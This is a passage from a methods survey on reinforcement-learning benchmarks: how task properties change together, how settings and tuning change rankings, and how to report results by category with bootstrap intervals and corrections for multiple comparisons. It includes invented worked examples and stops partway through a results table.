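Background videos of driving cars are unlike the distractions a working robot faces. A method could learn to ignore them and still fail in a kitchen, where clutter touches, hides or resembles the objects that matter. *DMC-VB* acknowledges that its distractors, videos of falling computer-generated objects, may not represent real tasks. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) reports that methods which learn to suppress distractors in training often do worse when new ones appear, or when something previously irrelevant becomes a safety hazard.

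*The Distracting Control Suite* argues that clean simulations are even less realistic than those with distractors, because real robots face changes in viewpoint, lighting and background. In the ordinary Control Suite, every change in the image corresponds to a change in the task, so the benchmark can't test whether a method filters out irrelevant content. Adding distractors to the simulator doesn't change the physics, so any drop in score must come from what the agent sees.

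This is a good defence of adding videos to test filtering, but it doesn't show that the resulting rankings will hold elsewhere. The Realistic ManiSkill results suggest they may not, because DreamerV3 does badly with moving videos but well in front of real rooms.

Shen and colleagues also used real footage, inserting irrelevant objects into frames from videos of people and robots at work. With their training method, four large pretrained encoders carried less information about the inserted objects and almost as much about the task. No agent acted on the encoders' features, so the experiment doesn't show which method would control a robot best.

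## Can the effects of these properties be separated?

Researchers can separate the effects in small artificial tasks, where they can change one property while holding the others fixed. They usually can't do this in the standard benchmarks, because the properties change together. Methods may therefore rank differently in a "sparse reward" category for a reason unrelated to reward.

### Properties that travel together

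| Benchmark | Actions | Input | Reward | Episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Discrete | Pixels | From frequent to very rare | Ends at game over |
| Control Suite | Continuous | State variables or pixels | Graded in 19 of 28 tasks | Always 1,000 steps |
| Gym locomotion | Continuous | State variables | At every step | Can end early |
| MiniGrid | Discrete | Small patch of a grid | Only on success | Short |

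Moving from Atari to the Control Suite changes the actions, the reward and the episodes at once. *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that standard benchmarks have this problem in general, because making a task harder often changes several properties together and researchers then can't tell which one caused an algorithm to fail.

An invented example shows what they would need. Let the lead be method A's score minus method B's, and take two properties, reward and actions:

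lead = base + sparse effect + continuous effect + interaction

The base is the lead on dense tasks with discrete actions. Each effect applies only to tasks with that property, and the interaction applies only to tasks with both. Suppose the leads are:

| | Discrete actions | Continuous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Dense reward | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Sparse reward | 0.00 | −0.20 |

If the only results are from dense-reward games and sparse-reward robot tasks, the lead falls from +0.10 to −0.20, and the cause could be the reward, the actions or any mixture of the two. Results for all four combinations of reward density and action type give a sparse-reward effect of −0.10, a continuous-action effect of −0.05 and an interaction of −0.15, so half of the fall appears only when both properties are present.

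Four yes-or-no properties make 16 combinations, and no benchmark in the table has tasks in all of them. Researchers have filled a few of these gaps. The Continuous Arcade Learning Environment runs the same Atari games with continuous instead of discrete actions, and the Control Suite has sparse and dense versions of the same cart-and-pole tasks.

### One robot in two benchmarks

Even a category as narrow as "one-legged hopping robot" can mix several properties. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, compared the Gym and Control Suite versions of the Hopper. Both run in the same physics simulator, and in both the robot has to hop forward without falling over. They differ in three main ways:

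- The Control Suite robot has an extra link in its torso, and so one more joint to control.
- Gym gives a bonus for staying upright and another for speed, minus a small cost for effort. The Control Suite reward always lies between 0 and 1.
- Gym ends the episode when the robot falls. The Control Suite carries on to 1,000 steps, and a fallen robot earns nothing, which makes the reward effectively sparser.

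Voelcker and colleagues ran SAC and two methods that add a learned model to it, MBPO and ALM, with 30 seeds each. They also ran the Gym version without early termination to see whether early termination alone explained the gap.

| Method | Gym | Gym without early termination | Control Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Solves the task | About the same | Struggles |
| MBPO | Level with SAC or better | Struggles | Earns no reward |
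| ALM | Level with SAC or better | About the same | Earns no reward |

A researcher who used only Gym would conclude that learning a model does no harm and may help, while one who used only the Control Suite would conclude that it severely hurts the agent's performance. Neither conclusion is reliable, because TD-MPC2 also learns a model and does well on the Control Suite version.

Early termination could explain MBPO's failure but not ALM's, since ALM scored about the same in Gym without early termination. The other possible causes are the extra joint, the reward and the way they combine with termination, but the experiment didn't vary these separately. Tuning could also be a cause, because all three methods ran with settings that suited Gym. However, some moderate tuning didn't fix either MBPO or ALM.

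The fourth method, DIAYN, learns skills without any reward by making them easy to tell apart. In the original Gym experiments it produced various hops and other movements. When Voelcker and colleagues repeated the experiment in the Control Suite, the robot moved straight into a fixed pose and stayed there. They attribute this to static poses being the easiest skills to distinguish when falling over doesn't end the episode. This comparison relies on pictures and their own reimplementation of DIAYN, so it is weaker evidence than the scores.

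Voelcker and colleagues argue that a method that does well on one task should also do well on others with a similar objective, even if the robots have different joints, as these two do. Otherwise, they say, the benchmark represents nothing beyond itself. That is a fair criticism of a label like "Hopper", though evidence from one robot can't show how often such labels fail. They would like to replace intuitive labels with measurable quantities, such as the effective horizon.

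### The same game with different settings

An Atari game can also change category when the software around it changes. Castro trained DQN under several common settings, with five runs each, and found that the settings could greatly affect its scores.

| Setting | What it does | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Frame skip | Repeats each action for several frames | Horizon and reward density, counted in decisions |
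| Frame stacking | Shows the agent several recent frames together | How much the agent can observe |
| Life-loss termination | Ends the episode when the player loses a life | Episode length |
| Reduced action set | Removes joystick moves that duplicate others | Size of the action space |

Frame skipping affects both horizon and reward density. With the usual frame skip of four, a reward five seconds away is 75 decisions away, and a discount factor of 0.99 leaves it 47% of its value. Without frame skipping, the same reward is 300 decisions away and keeps 5% of its value, so an agent that learns from discounted rewards faces a much longer task in the same game. Skipping also makes reward look denser. If one frame in 40 gives a reward, an agent that acts on every frame gets one on 2.5% of its steps, and an agent that acts on every fourth frame gets one on up to 10%.

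Life-loss termination is off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium but on by default in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3, so two researchers can train on the same game with episodes of different lengths without intending to.

Most libraries default to the reduced action set, which leaves the agent 4 actions in Breakout and 8 in Phoenix. With this set, the agent does not have to learn that several actions are equivalent.

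Castro varied these settings only for DQN, so the experiments are evidence that the settings change the task, but not that they change the ranking of methods. Sticky actions did change a ranking on the BRIDGE tasks, where DQN did better than PPO without them and worse with them. A label such as "long horizon" therefore applies only to a game under particular settings.

### Artificial tasks with adjustable properties

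Rajan and colleagues' MDP Playground software has separate settings for reward density, reward delay, randomness, irrelevant features and diameter (the greatest distance between any two states). For continuous actions, researchers can also set the allowed range of the actions and the time unit (how long each action lasts).

In the continuous task, the agent pushes an object towards a target and earns reward for the distance it covers. Rajan and colleagues varied only the time unit and found that DDPG, the actor-critic method that TD3 improves on, did best at an intermediate value. They then tuned the time unit on more complex robot tasks, including Gym's HalfCheetah, and in some cases doubled the default score. The time unit affected results on these tasks as much as many changes of method do, though papers rarely mention it.

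Another experiment started with the object moving in two relevant dimensions and added dimensions that did not affect the reward. Scores fell, although the underlying problem was exactly as hard as before.

Experiments like these take little compute. A full DQN run of 20,000 steps took about 35 seconds on one laptop core, so an experiment with five reward delays and ten seeds took half an hour. One DQN run on Atari took four days of processor time, roughly enough for 10,000 of the small runs.

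Tests that need little compute also help to catch false category effects. In one version of a popular software package, DQN did well on tasks with image input and Rainbow did poorly. Rajan and colleagues examined Rainbow's parts and traced the difference to a bug in the code that adds noise for exploration, not to the image input. They saw the same fault on more complex tasks.

Properties that can be set separately may still have effects that depend on each other. In the continuous task, the best action range shrank as the time unit grew. In the discrete tasks, the diameter and the number of actions can't be set fully independently, because the number of actions equals the number of states divided by the diameter. With eight states, raising the diameter from 1 to 2 cuts the actions from eight to four, so a researcher who wants a longer task with eight actions needs sixteen states.

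### Testing one capability at a time

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduces bsuite, a fixed collection of small experiments. Each experiment tests a particular ability, such as memory or exploration, and gives a score from 0 to 1. A chart summarises the scores under seven headings. Most experiments come in a range of sizes, so researchers can see whether a method breaks down and at what size.

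In the memory experiment, the agent sees one of two signals at the first step and must report which one at step N. Osband and colleagues compared three agents on lengths up to 100. DQN and Bootstrapped DQN, a version that keeps several value estimates to guide exploration, learned nothing beyond a length of 1. A2C, an actor-critic agent with a recurrent network, did well up to about 30 steps and no better than chance beyond that, because its training procedure passed errors back through only 30 steps.

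The exploration experiment, deep sea, is an N by N grid. The agent drops one row at each step and moves left or right. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, but moving right every time earns a reward of 1. The small penalties steer the agent away from the reward. Random play finds it with a probability of only 1/2ᴺ, so it almost never succeeds on a large grid. Only Bootstrapped DQN scored well, and its learning time grew gradually with grid size.

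A2C does better on memory tasks and Bootstrapped DQN does better on exploration tasks. This clear reversal still doesn't isolate the effect of reward density or horizon, because enlarging the deep-sea grid lengthens episodes, adds states and makes the reward harder to find at the same time.

The seven headings overlap as well. The cart-and-pole task and a task about driving a weak car up a hill each count towards basic learning, credit assignment (working out which actions earned a reward) and generalisation, so a bad result on either lowers three scores. Rajan and colleagues similarly object that researchers can't control bsuite's properties individually, and add that it has no tasks with continuous actions.

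### Measuring difficulty instead of naming it

Conserva and Rauber, in *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022), divide a task's difficulty into two parts. Visitation complexity is how hard it is to reach all the states. Estimation complexity is how hard it is to work out a good policy from the data the agent has gathered. Their software, Colosseum, computes a measure suited to each:

- **Diameter** takes the expected number of steps between two states by the fastest route, for the two states that are furthest apart. It reflects visitation.
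- **Value norm** is the largest standard deviation, over all states and actions, in the value of the state that comes next. It reflects estimation, and it is zero if nothing is random.

Conserva and Rauber tested these measures by changing one thing at a time in a grid world. When they made the environment more likely to replace the agent's action with a random one, the diameter rose sharply and the value norm fell. Random moves make it harder to reach a chosen square, but they also make neighbouring squares more alike in value. This one change therefore made the task harder in one way and easier in another, and neither measure alone tracked how well a near-optimal agent did.

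Colosseum uses the two measures to choose its benchmark tasks, four sets of 20 spread across low and high values of both. This is a more principled way to fill the gaps between combinations than collecting existing tasks. The limitation, as with BRIDGE, is that the calculations need a complete list of states.

### Do results from small tasks carry over?

The effect of the time unit carried over from a toy task to HalfCheetah, and delaying rewards hurt DQN on Q*bert as it did on small tasks. Both are trends within one method, and there is much less evidence that rankings of methods carry over. Rajan and colleagues found that shifting, scaling and rotating images hurt DQN more than Rainbow or A3C. This agrees with the usual order of those methods on larger tasks, but many other differences could produce the same order.

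They recommend their software for designing and debugging agents, but warn that small tasks probably distinguish less well between similar methods. The best settings don't transfer, and the toy control task doesn't model how a robot's joints affect each other.

Conserva and Rauber ran four neural network agents from bsuite on small tasks, giving them observations instead of the underlying states. DQN did best, and its scores depended mostly on the diameter, while the other three agents' scores depended mostly on the value norm. The same task could therefore be hard for different agents for different reasons. Bootstrapped DQN did worse than it had in bsuite because it often ran out of its 40 minutes of computing time.

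The agent's observations matter here, but the two measures do not account for them. A grid has the same diameter whether the agent receives its own coordinates or a cluttered image of the grid. *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (2025) therefore calls for benchmark software that lets researchers change the observations, and enlarge a grid without changing its reward structure.

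### When two properties interact

The value of dense reward may depend on the length of the task. *ERA* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2025) trained a small vision-language model on simulated household tasks, such as washing a lettuce and putting it in the fridge, and on shorter simulated robot-arm tasks, such as stacking blocks. It compared a reward for success alone with a denser reward that also gave credit for intermediate progress and good behaviour.

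| Tasks | Success reward only | Dense reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household jobs (longer) | 46% | 60% | 14 points |
| Robot arm (shorter) | About 42% | 43.8% | 2.1 points |

These are success rates on kinds of task the model had not trained on. The 12-point difference between the gains is an estimate of the interaction, and Chen and colleagues conclude that dense reward is especially important for long tasks. This is plausible, since a reward at the end gives little guidance about any one of twenty earlier steps.

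Like a comparison between benchmarks, this one changes several things at once. In the household jobs, the model chooses commands such as "find an apple", while the robot arm needs seven numbers for its position and grip. The dense rewards also differ. In the household jobs, the agent earns 1 for each subgoal, such as getting the apple clean, and loses 0.5 for an impossible action. The robot arm earns 1 for first getting close to a relevant object, and gains or loses 0.5 according to how accurately the model describes the scene. Perhaps the robot arm's rewards are simply less useful. Training on household jobs of different lengths, with the same commands and rewards, would show whether length matters.

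Chen and colleagues also compared assigning credit to each word the model produced with assigning it to the model's whole response at each turn. Crediting whole responses did better on both kinds of task, but its lead was larger on the household jobs (12 points) than on the robot arm (8.4 points).

### Does a category rank methods alike?

Since no one can separate every property, a more modest question is whether a category is useful at all. If it is, its members should rank methods in similar ways, and more so than tasks chosen at random. Researchers can check this in three steps:

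1. For every two tasks in the category, count the pairs of methods that they put in opposite orders (the Kendall-tau distance), and average the counts.
2. Do the same for many random groups with the same number of tasks.
3. Compare. A coherent category disagrees internally less than nearly all of the random groups.

The random groups should come from the same benchmark. If they mixed Atari games with robot tasks, any set of Atari games might look coherent just because they were all Atari games.

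Random groups are necessary because small groups often produce surprising winners. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compares methods that learn continuous control from recorded data, using 57 datasets. In random subsets, the winner differed from the overall winner this often:

| Datasets in the subset | Different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
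| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

A random group of ten tasks produces a new winner about a quarter of the time, so a new winner in a ten-task category could be due to chance.

Colosseum's results include a category that passes. In one of its sets, the agent never starts over and the environment never replaces its actions at random. Conserva and Rauber list scores there for Q-learning, which learns a table of values, and PSRL, which repeatedly samples a plausible version of the environment and plans for it. With two methods, the test comes down to whether the same one wins on every task in a family. This table leaves out four tasks on which the two were within 0.01 of each other:

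| Family | Tasks | Q-learning wins | PSRL wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Grid with rooms | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| SimpleGrid | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| FrozenLake | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| RiverSwim | 2 | 0 | 2 |

PSRL's four wins could fall among the 16 tasks in 1,820 ways, and only two of those would give every family a single winner, so chance is a poor explanation for that pattern.

Consistent results within a category don't show what caused them. Q-learning beats PSRL on all four SimpleGrid tasks, but PSRL often used up its ten minutes of computing time before a quarter of the steps were over, so the grids may favour Q-learning because planning in them takes a lot of computation. The consistency also depends on which methods are compared. Against UCRL2, Q-learning wins two of the four tasks, loses one and ties one.

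Agent rankings are less consistent within the sparse-reward group of the 2016 Atari taxonomy. This group contains six of the ten games on which Lintunen and Machado compared Wayfarer with three other agents. The four agents form six pairs, and two unrelated rankings would order three of those pairs differently on average. The rankings on two sparse-reward games differ on 2.8 pairs on average, compared with 3.0 for any two of the ten games. Of the 210 possible groups of six games, 38 (18%) have rankings at least as consistent as those in the sparse-reward group.

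One problem is that the test gives a tiny gap between scores the same weight as a huge one. On Freeway the four scores are almost equal, so their order there means little. The order is much more consistent across the three games behind Wayfarer's lead, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture. But a group chosen because its scores agree will pass the test automatically, so scores from other agents would be needed to confirm that these three games form a category.

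## How much data does a claim about one category need?

A claim about one category needs more runs per task than most papers use, and often more tasks than the benchmark has in that category. With five runs per game, an average over 57 Atari games uses 285 runs, but one over the seven sparse-reward games in the 2016 taxonomy uses only 35. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so it is nearly three times as large for the seven games (√(57/7) ≈ 2.9) if all the games are equally noisy.

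Splitting by several properties at once makes the groups smaller still. The four properties give 16 combinations, an average of three or four Atari games each. But every Atari game in the standard benchmark has discrete actions and no added distractors, so at most four of the combinations can contain any games.

Rankings from small groups of datasets also differ by chance. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* groups its 57 continuous-control datasets by who or what recorded them, such as people, scripted controllers or trained agents, and compares the rankings of ten methods between groups. The average Kendall's τ is about 0.17, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. For random groups of the same sizes, the average is only slightly higher, at about 0.26. Small groups and differences between individual datasets therefore explain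 most of the disagreement, and the source of the data adds only a little.

Results can also vary widely from run to run. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN 250 times on a cart-and-pole task with the same settings. About 70% of the runs failed, with returns around 20, and the rest reached around 250. A researcher who did only three runs would have a 34% chance of seeing only failures.

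### A confidence interval for one category

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a 95% confidence interval with each aggregate score. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score. They calculate the interval with a stratified bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment by resampling the runs within each task.

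Here are invented normalised scores for two methods on a category of seven sparse-reward tasks, with five runs each:

| Task | Method A, five runs | A's mean | Method B, five runs | B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.3 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.0 |
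| 4 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Mean | | 0.40 | | 0.30 |

A leads by 0.10. The interval for that lead takes four steps:

1. For each method and task, draw five scores at random from the five available, putting each one back before the next draw. Some runs will appear more than once and others not at all.
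2. Average the 35 drawn scores for each method, and subtract B's average from A's.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions.
4. Sort the results, and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The interval runs from the lowest remaining value to the highest.

On task 2, for example, one draw for A might be 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.9 (mean 0.18), and another might be 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 (mean 0.60). Across all seven tasks, the interval for A's lead is about 0.03 to 0.17. The same steps work for an interquartile mean or any other statistic if it replaces the average in step 2.

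The interval is for the difference between the methods because two separate intervals can overlap even when one method is clearly better.

Five runs may not be enough for a reliable interval. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on Atari 100k by checking how often its intervals contained the true score. Reliable intervals required about 5 to 10 runs per game for an average over 26 games, but at least 20 to 30 for a single game. With only three runs, the intervals were too narrow even for the 26-game average. A category of seven tasks falls between a single game and the 26-game average.

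They also recommend reporting the probability of improvement, the chance that a run of A beats a run of B on a randomly chosen task. It is calculated by comparing each of A's five runs on a task with each of B's, counting ties as half a win, and averaging the results over the tasks. On task 5, A wins 23 of the 25 comparisons. Over all seven tasks the probability is 0.58, only a little above the 0.5 of a coin toss, because most of A's lead comes from tasks 2 and 5.

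Agarwal and colleagues advise against simply labelling results significant or not significant, because people often read "not significant" as "no difference". SPR's improvement over DER on Atari 100k was not significant with 5 to 15 runs per game, but it became significant with more runs. This misreading is easier to make in a small category, where the data can rarely rule out a useful improvement.

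### These seven tasks, or all tasks like them?

The interval from 0.03 to 0.17 shows how much A's lead might change if someone trained both methods again on the same seven tasks. A claim about sparse-reward tasks in general also depends on which seven tasks the benchmark includes.

To account for this, the bootstrap can first draw seven tasks, again with replacement, and then draw runs within each one. Each resample uses the same drawn tasks for both methods. The interval for A's lead then widens to roughly −0.03 to 0.25, which includes zero. About one resample in ten leaves out both task 2 and task 5, and A has no advantage on the other five tasks taken together.

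With 100 runs per task, the interval for the same seven tasks would shrink to about ±0.02, but the interval that allows for the choice of tasks would still be about ±0.1. Only more tasks would make this second interval much narrower. Agarwal and colleagues also got much wider intervals on the full Atari benchmark when they resampled the games as well as the runs.

Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because it treats the seven tasks as a random sample of all sparse-reward tasks, and nobody chose the Atari games that way. A researcher with seven games can say that A beats B on those games, but the claim that A beats B on sparse-reward tasks in general is still a hypothesis.

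### Forty comparisons

Five methods form ten pairs, so comparing every pair in four categories takes 40 tests. Suppose the methods are all equally good and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

On average, two of the 40 tests would look significant by chance. The tests aren't independent, because each method's scores appear in several of them. This somewhat lowers the 87% chance of at least one false positive, but it also makes false positives cluster. If one method has unlucky runs in a category, the other four methods may all seem to beat it there.

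Confidence intervals have the same problem, since two of 40 intervals would exclude zero by chance. Researchers have several ways to deal with it.

Researchers can choose the categories and comparisons before seeing any results. Comparing one new method with four rivals in one category takes only four tests, which reduces the chance of a false positive to at most about 19%. Choosing the category afterwards adds hidden comparisons. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* searched 8,000 random subsets of its datasets and found one subset of 10 datasets on which Decision Transformer came first and another of 12 on which BCQ did, by both interquartile mean and optimality gap, although ACT comes first on the full set. Someone could probably find a property that most datasets in either subset share and present it as a category.

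They can also correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.125% for 40 tests and makes each interval about 65% wider. In the seven-task example, the lower end of the interval for A's lead would fall from 0.03 to about zero. This correction protects against false positives but makes real differences harder to detect. Holm's method, which relaxes the threshold after each significant result, gives the same protection and detects at least as many differences.

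A hierarchical model uses the other categories to judge whether a surprising result is plausible. Suppose A's lead is 0.02 on average over all categories and typically varies by 0.05 from one category to another. In the sparse category the measured lead is 0.10, with a standard error (the typical size of the error) of 0.07. The model gives the category's own data a weight of

0.05² / (0.05² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.34

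and estimates the lead as 0.02 + 0.34 × (0.10 − 0.02), or about 0.05. It treats half of the measured lead as probably noise. The weakness is that the typical variation between categories is itself hard to estimate from only four of them. The model would also underestimate a category that really is an exception.

The most convincing check is to test the one surprising result on new tasks, where it needs no correction because it is the only comparison. This is difficult for sparse-reward Atari games because the taxonomy lists only seven. New tasks would have to come from another benchmark, such as MiniGrid, with different inputs and episode lengths. If the result holds there, the claim is stronger, but if it fails, the reason will be unclear.

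### Is the advantage larger in one category?

Evidence that A is better on sparse tasks doesn't show that reward density matters. That requires an interaction test, which tests whether A's advantage is larger on sparse tasks than on dense ones.

Suppose the benchmark also has seven dense-reward tasks with the same amount of noise:

| | A's lead | 95% interval | Excludes zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse tasks | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.17 | Yes |
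| Dense tasks | 0.05 | −0.02 to 0.12 | No |
| Sparse lead minus dense lead | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 | No |

The last row shows that the data don't support the claim that A's advantage is specific to sparse reward, even though its lead is significant there and not on dense tasks. The advantage could easily be the same in both categories, or even larger on dense tasks. The bootstrap gives the interval in that row if step 2 calculates both leads in each resample and subtracts one from the other.

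Interaction tests need a lot of data. In this example, the interval for A's lead over all 14 tasks is about ±0.05, but the interval for the difference between the two leads is ±0.10 because the errors in both leads contribute to it. Making the second interval as narrow as the first would take four times as many runs, or 20 per task instead of five, and the result would still apply only to these 14 tasks.

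A claim that the ranking reverses needs even stronger evidence. A must be ahead in one category and B in the other, so the two intervals should lie on opposite sides of zero.

The result of an interaction test can also depend on whether leads are measured as differences or ratios. In the 100-run Atari data, SPR's lead over DER as a difference is more than three times as large on all the games except Boxing and Up'n Down as on the dense-reward games, but as a ratio it is almost the same for both groups. Either scale can be reasonable, so researchers should choose one before looking at the results.

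### How tuning creates category differences

No number of runs will help if the tuning favoured one category. In this invented example, two methods each have two possible settings:

| Method and setting | Dense tasks | Sparse tasks | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, setting 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| A, setting 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| B, setting 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| B, setting 2 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.575 |

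A researcher who tunes on dense tasks will choose setting 1 for both methods, and A will win on dense tasks and B on sparse ones. If the researcher tunes on sparse tasks, they will choose setting 2 for both, and B will win on dense tasks and A on sparse ones. If they tune separately for each category, A will win in both.

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much a method relies on this kind of tuning:

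sensitivity = mean score with the best setting for each task − mean score with the best single setting for all tasks

If the two categories above are treated as two tasks, A's sensitivity is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15 and B's is 0.60 − 0.575 = 0.025. Adkins and colleagues calculated this measure for PPO and six variants of it on five simulated robots, with 625 settings and 200 runs for each. The three variants that rescale PPO's estimates of how much better an action is than usual all scored higher than plain PPO after tuning for each robot. They were also more sensitive, and for two of them sensitivity rose by more than the score did. All five tasks involve making a robot move, so even a narrow category can need different settings for each task.

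Settings also transfer poorly between Atari games. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, varied 12 kinds of setting for two agents on 26 games, in about 108,000 runs. The ranking of batch sizes (how many stored steps the agent learns from at once) was nearly opposite on Kangaroo and Gopher. The researchers also scored how much the ranking of settings changed between games, agents and two amounts of training, and it changed most between games. The score is biased towards that result because it uses the gap between a setting's best and worst rank, which is naturally wider over 26 games than over two agents. The near-reversal between Kangaroo and Gopher is more direct evidence. Obando-Ceron and colleagues question the common practice of tuning on three to five games and evaluating on the full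 set, and they consider the distinction between sparse and dense reward too coarse for choosing settings.

One response is to use a single setting for every task. Patterson and colleagues try every setting on every task with a few runs, convert the scores to a common scale and choose the setting with the best average. They then run that setting many more times. In their example on six small tasks, DQN looked reliable when they tuned it for each task. With one setting for all six, it did worse than random play on two of them, because the setting with the best average gained on other tasks at the expense of those two.

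The same could happen to a whole category. If seven of 57 games have sparse rewards, the setting with the best average will mostly suit the other 50. A method might then score poorly on the sparse games only because it needed a different setting there. Chang and colleagues use one fixed setting for their method on more than 50 tasks. This rules out tuning by category, but the tasks on which they developed the method may still have influenced the setting.

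Tuning also adds error, because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. The published Atari 100k scores for the SUNRISE method were the best of eight settings for each game, with three runs per setting. Agarwal and colleagues applied the same procedure to DER using a dummy setting that had no effect, and this alone reproduced much of SUNRISE's improvement over DER. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends using one set of runs to choose the settings and new runs to compare the methods.

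Even with new runs, a small tuning budget can produce the wrong ranking. In the 2024 benchmark paper, Patterson and colleagues simulated 10,000 studies that tuned and ranked four methods. With three runs, the ranking was wrong in 47% of studies on the acrobot and 54% on Cliff World, a small grid world. With 30 runs, the rates were still 22% and 14%.

Castro recommends tuning on one set of games and comparing methods on another. For claims about categories, both sets would also need a similar mix of categories, which is hard to arrange with only seven sparse-reward games.

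If researchers have to choose, trying more settings may matter more than repeating the same one. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, scores varied more between settings than between random seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of method and dataset. The best score usually came close to its final level after 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of methods on continuous-control tasks was still changing then.

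Some differences between categories remain after heavy tuning. With up to 200 tuning trials per method and dataset, CQL, a method for learning from recorded data, ranked last of ten methods on continuous control. On Atari it ranked third of five, ahead of two methods that had beaten it on continuous control. Poor tuning is therefore unlikely to explain this reversal, although the two groups of tasks differ in much more than their actions.

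## How should results be reported by category, and when is an average enough?

An average is enough when the benchmark's mix of tasks matches the intended use, or when one method leads in every category. Otherwise, researchers should also report a score for each category and define the categories before seeing any results.

### A procedure for reporting by category

1. State the question. "Which method is better?" has no single answer, but "Does planning help when reward is sparse?" tells the researcher which methods and tasks to compare.
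2. Label the tasks by written rules before training anything. Each rule needs a measure and a threshold, such as "sparse means that random play earns a reward on fewer than 1% of steps". Tasks that fit no label go into a group called "other", so that every task belongs to exactly one group.
3. Choose tasks to fill the groups that matter for the question. A question about reward and horizon needs tasks in all four combinations of the two.
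4. Tune every method on separate tasks, with the same number of trials, and then fix the settings.
5. Train each method again with new random seeds. Report a score for each category with its interval and number of tasks, a score for each task, and an overall score with its weights.
6. Word the claim for the category, as in "better on dense-reward, short-horizon tasks".

A category that contains near-duplicate tasks holds less evidence than its task count suggests. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) compared the published scores of dozens of algorithms and found that Alien and Ms. Pac-Man were the most strongly correlated pair of Atari games. Both are maze games with very similar rules.

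Researchers can apply some useful labels only after they have results. *AGAR* (2026), a paper on language models that improve programs, calls a task saturated when all four conditions score within 1% of each other. Six of its 19 tasks fit this rule. The researchers applied it before they looked at the rankings, which keeps them from dropping tasks to favour a method. The label still depends on the four conditions, since a fifth might score higher on a task where these four tie.

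Tuning can change how algorithms rank. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, IQL trailed BCQ on 49 datasets when both used settings based on the original papers, but overtook it after tuning. Aitchison and colleagues suggest tuning on the Atari games Assault, Ms. Pac-Man and Yars' Revenge and testing on five others.

A report should state the weights behind an overall score because readers can't guess them. *GameAtlas* (2026), a test of language-model agents on game-development tasks, gives 89 tasks a weight of 1 and two long tasks a weight of 4. Those two make up 8% of the overall score, instead of the 2% they would with equal weights. *GameAtlas* also reports the unweighted mean and a score for each discipline, so readers can see how much the extra weight affects the score.

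### A complete report with invented numbers

In this invented example, method B is an actor-critic agent, and method A is the same agent with a planner added.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | On which kinds of task does the planner help? |
| Tasks | 12 simulated robot tasks, all with continuous actions, state variables and no distractors |
| Reward label | Dense if random play earns a varying reward on at least 20% of steps, sparse if on fewer than 1% |
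| Horizon label | Steps a scripted solution needs to finish the task: short if at most 100, long if at least 500 |
| Tasks that fit no label | None |
| Tuning | 50 settings per method on four other tasks, one from each category, then one setting per method for all 12 tasks |
| Runs | 10 new runs per method and task, each of 1 million steps |
| Score | Mean return over 100 episodes after training, divided by the highest possible return |

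The results follow, with the three task scores in each category listed in the same order for both methods:

| Category | Tasks | A, by task | B, by task | A | B | A's lead (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, short | 3 | 0.90, 0.82, 0.74 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16) |
| Dense, long | 3 | 0.62, 0.55, 0.48 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) |
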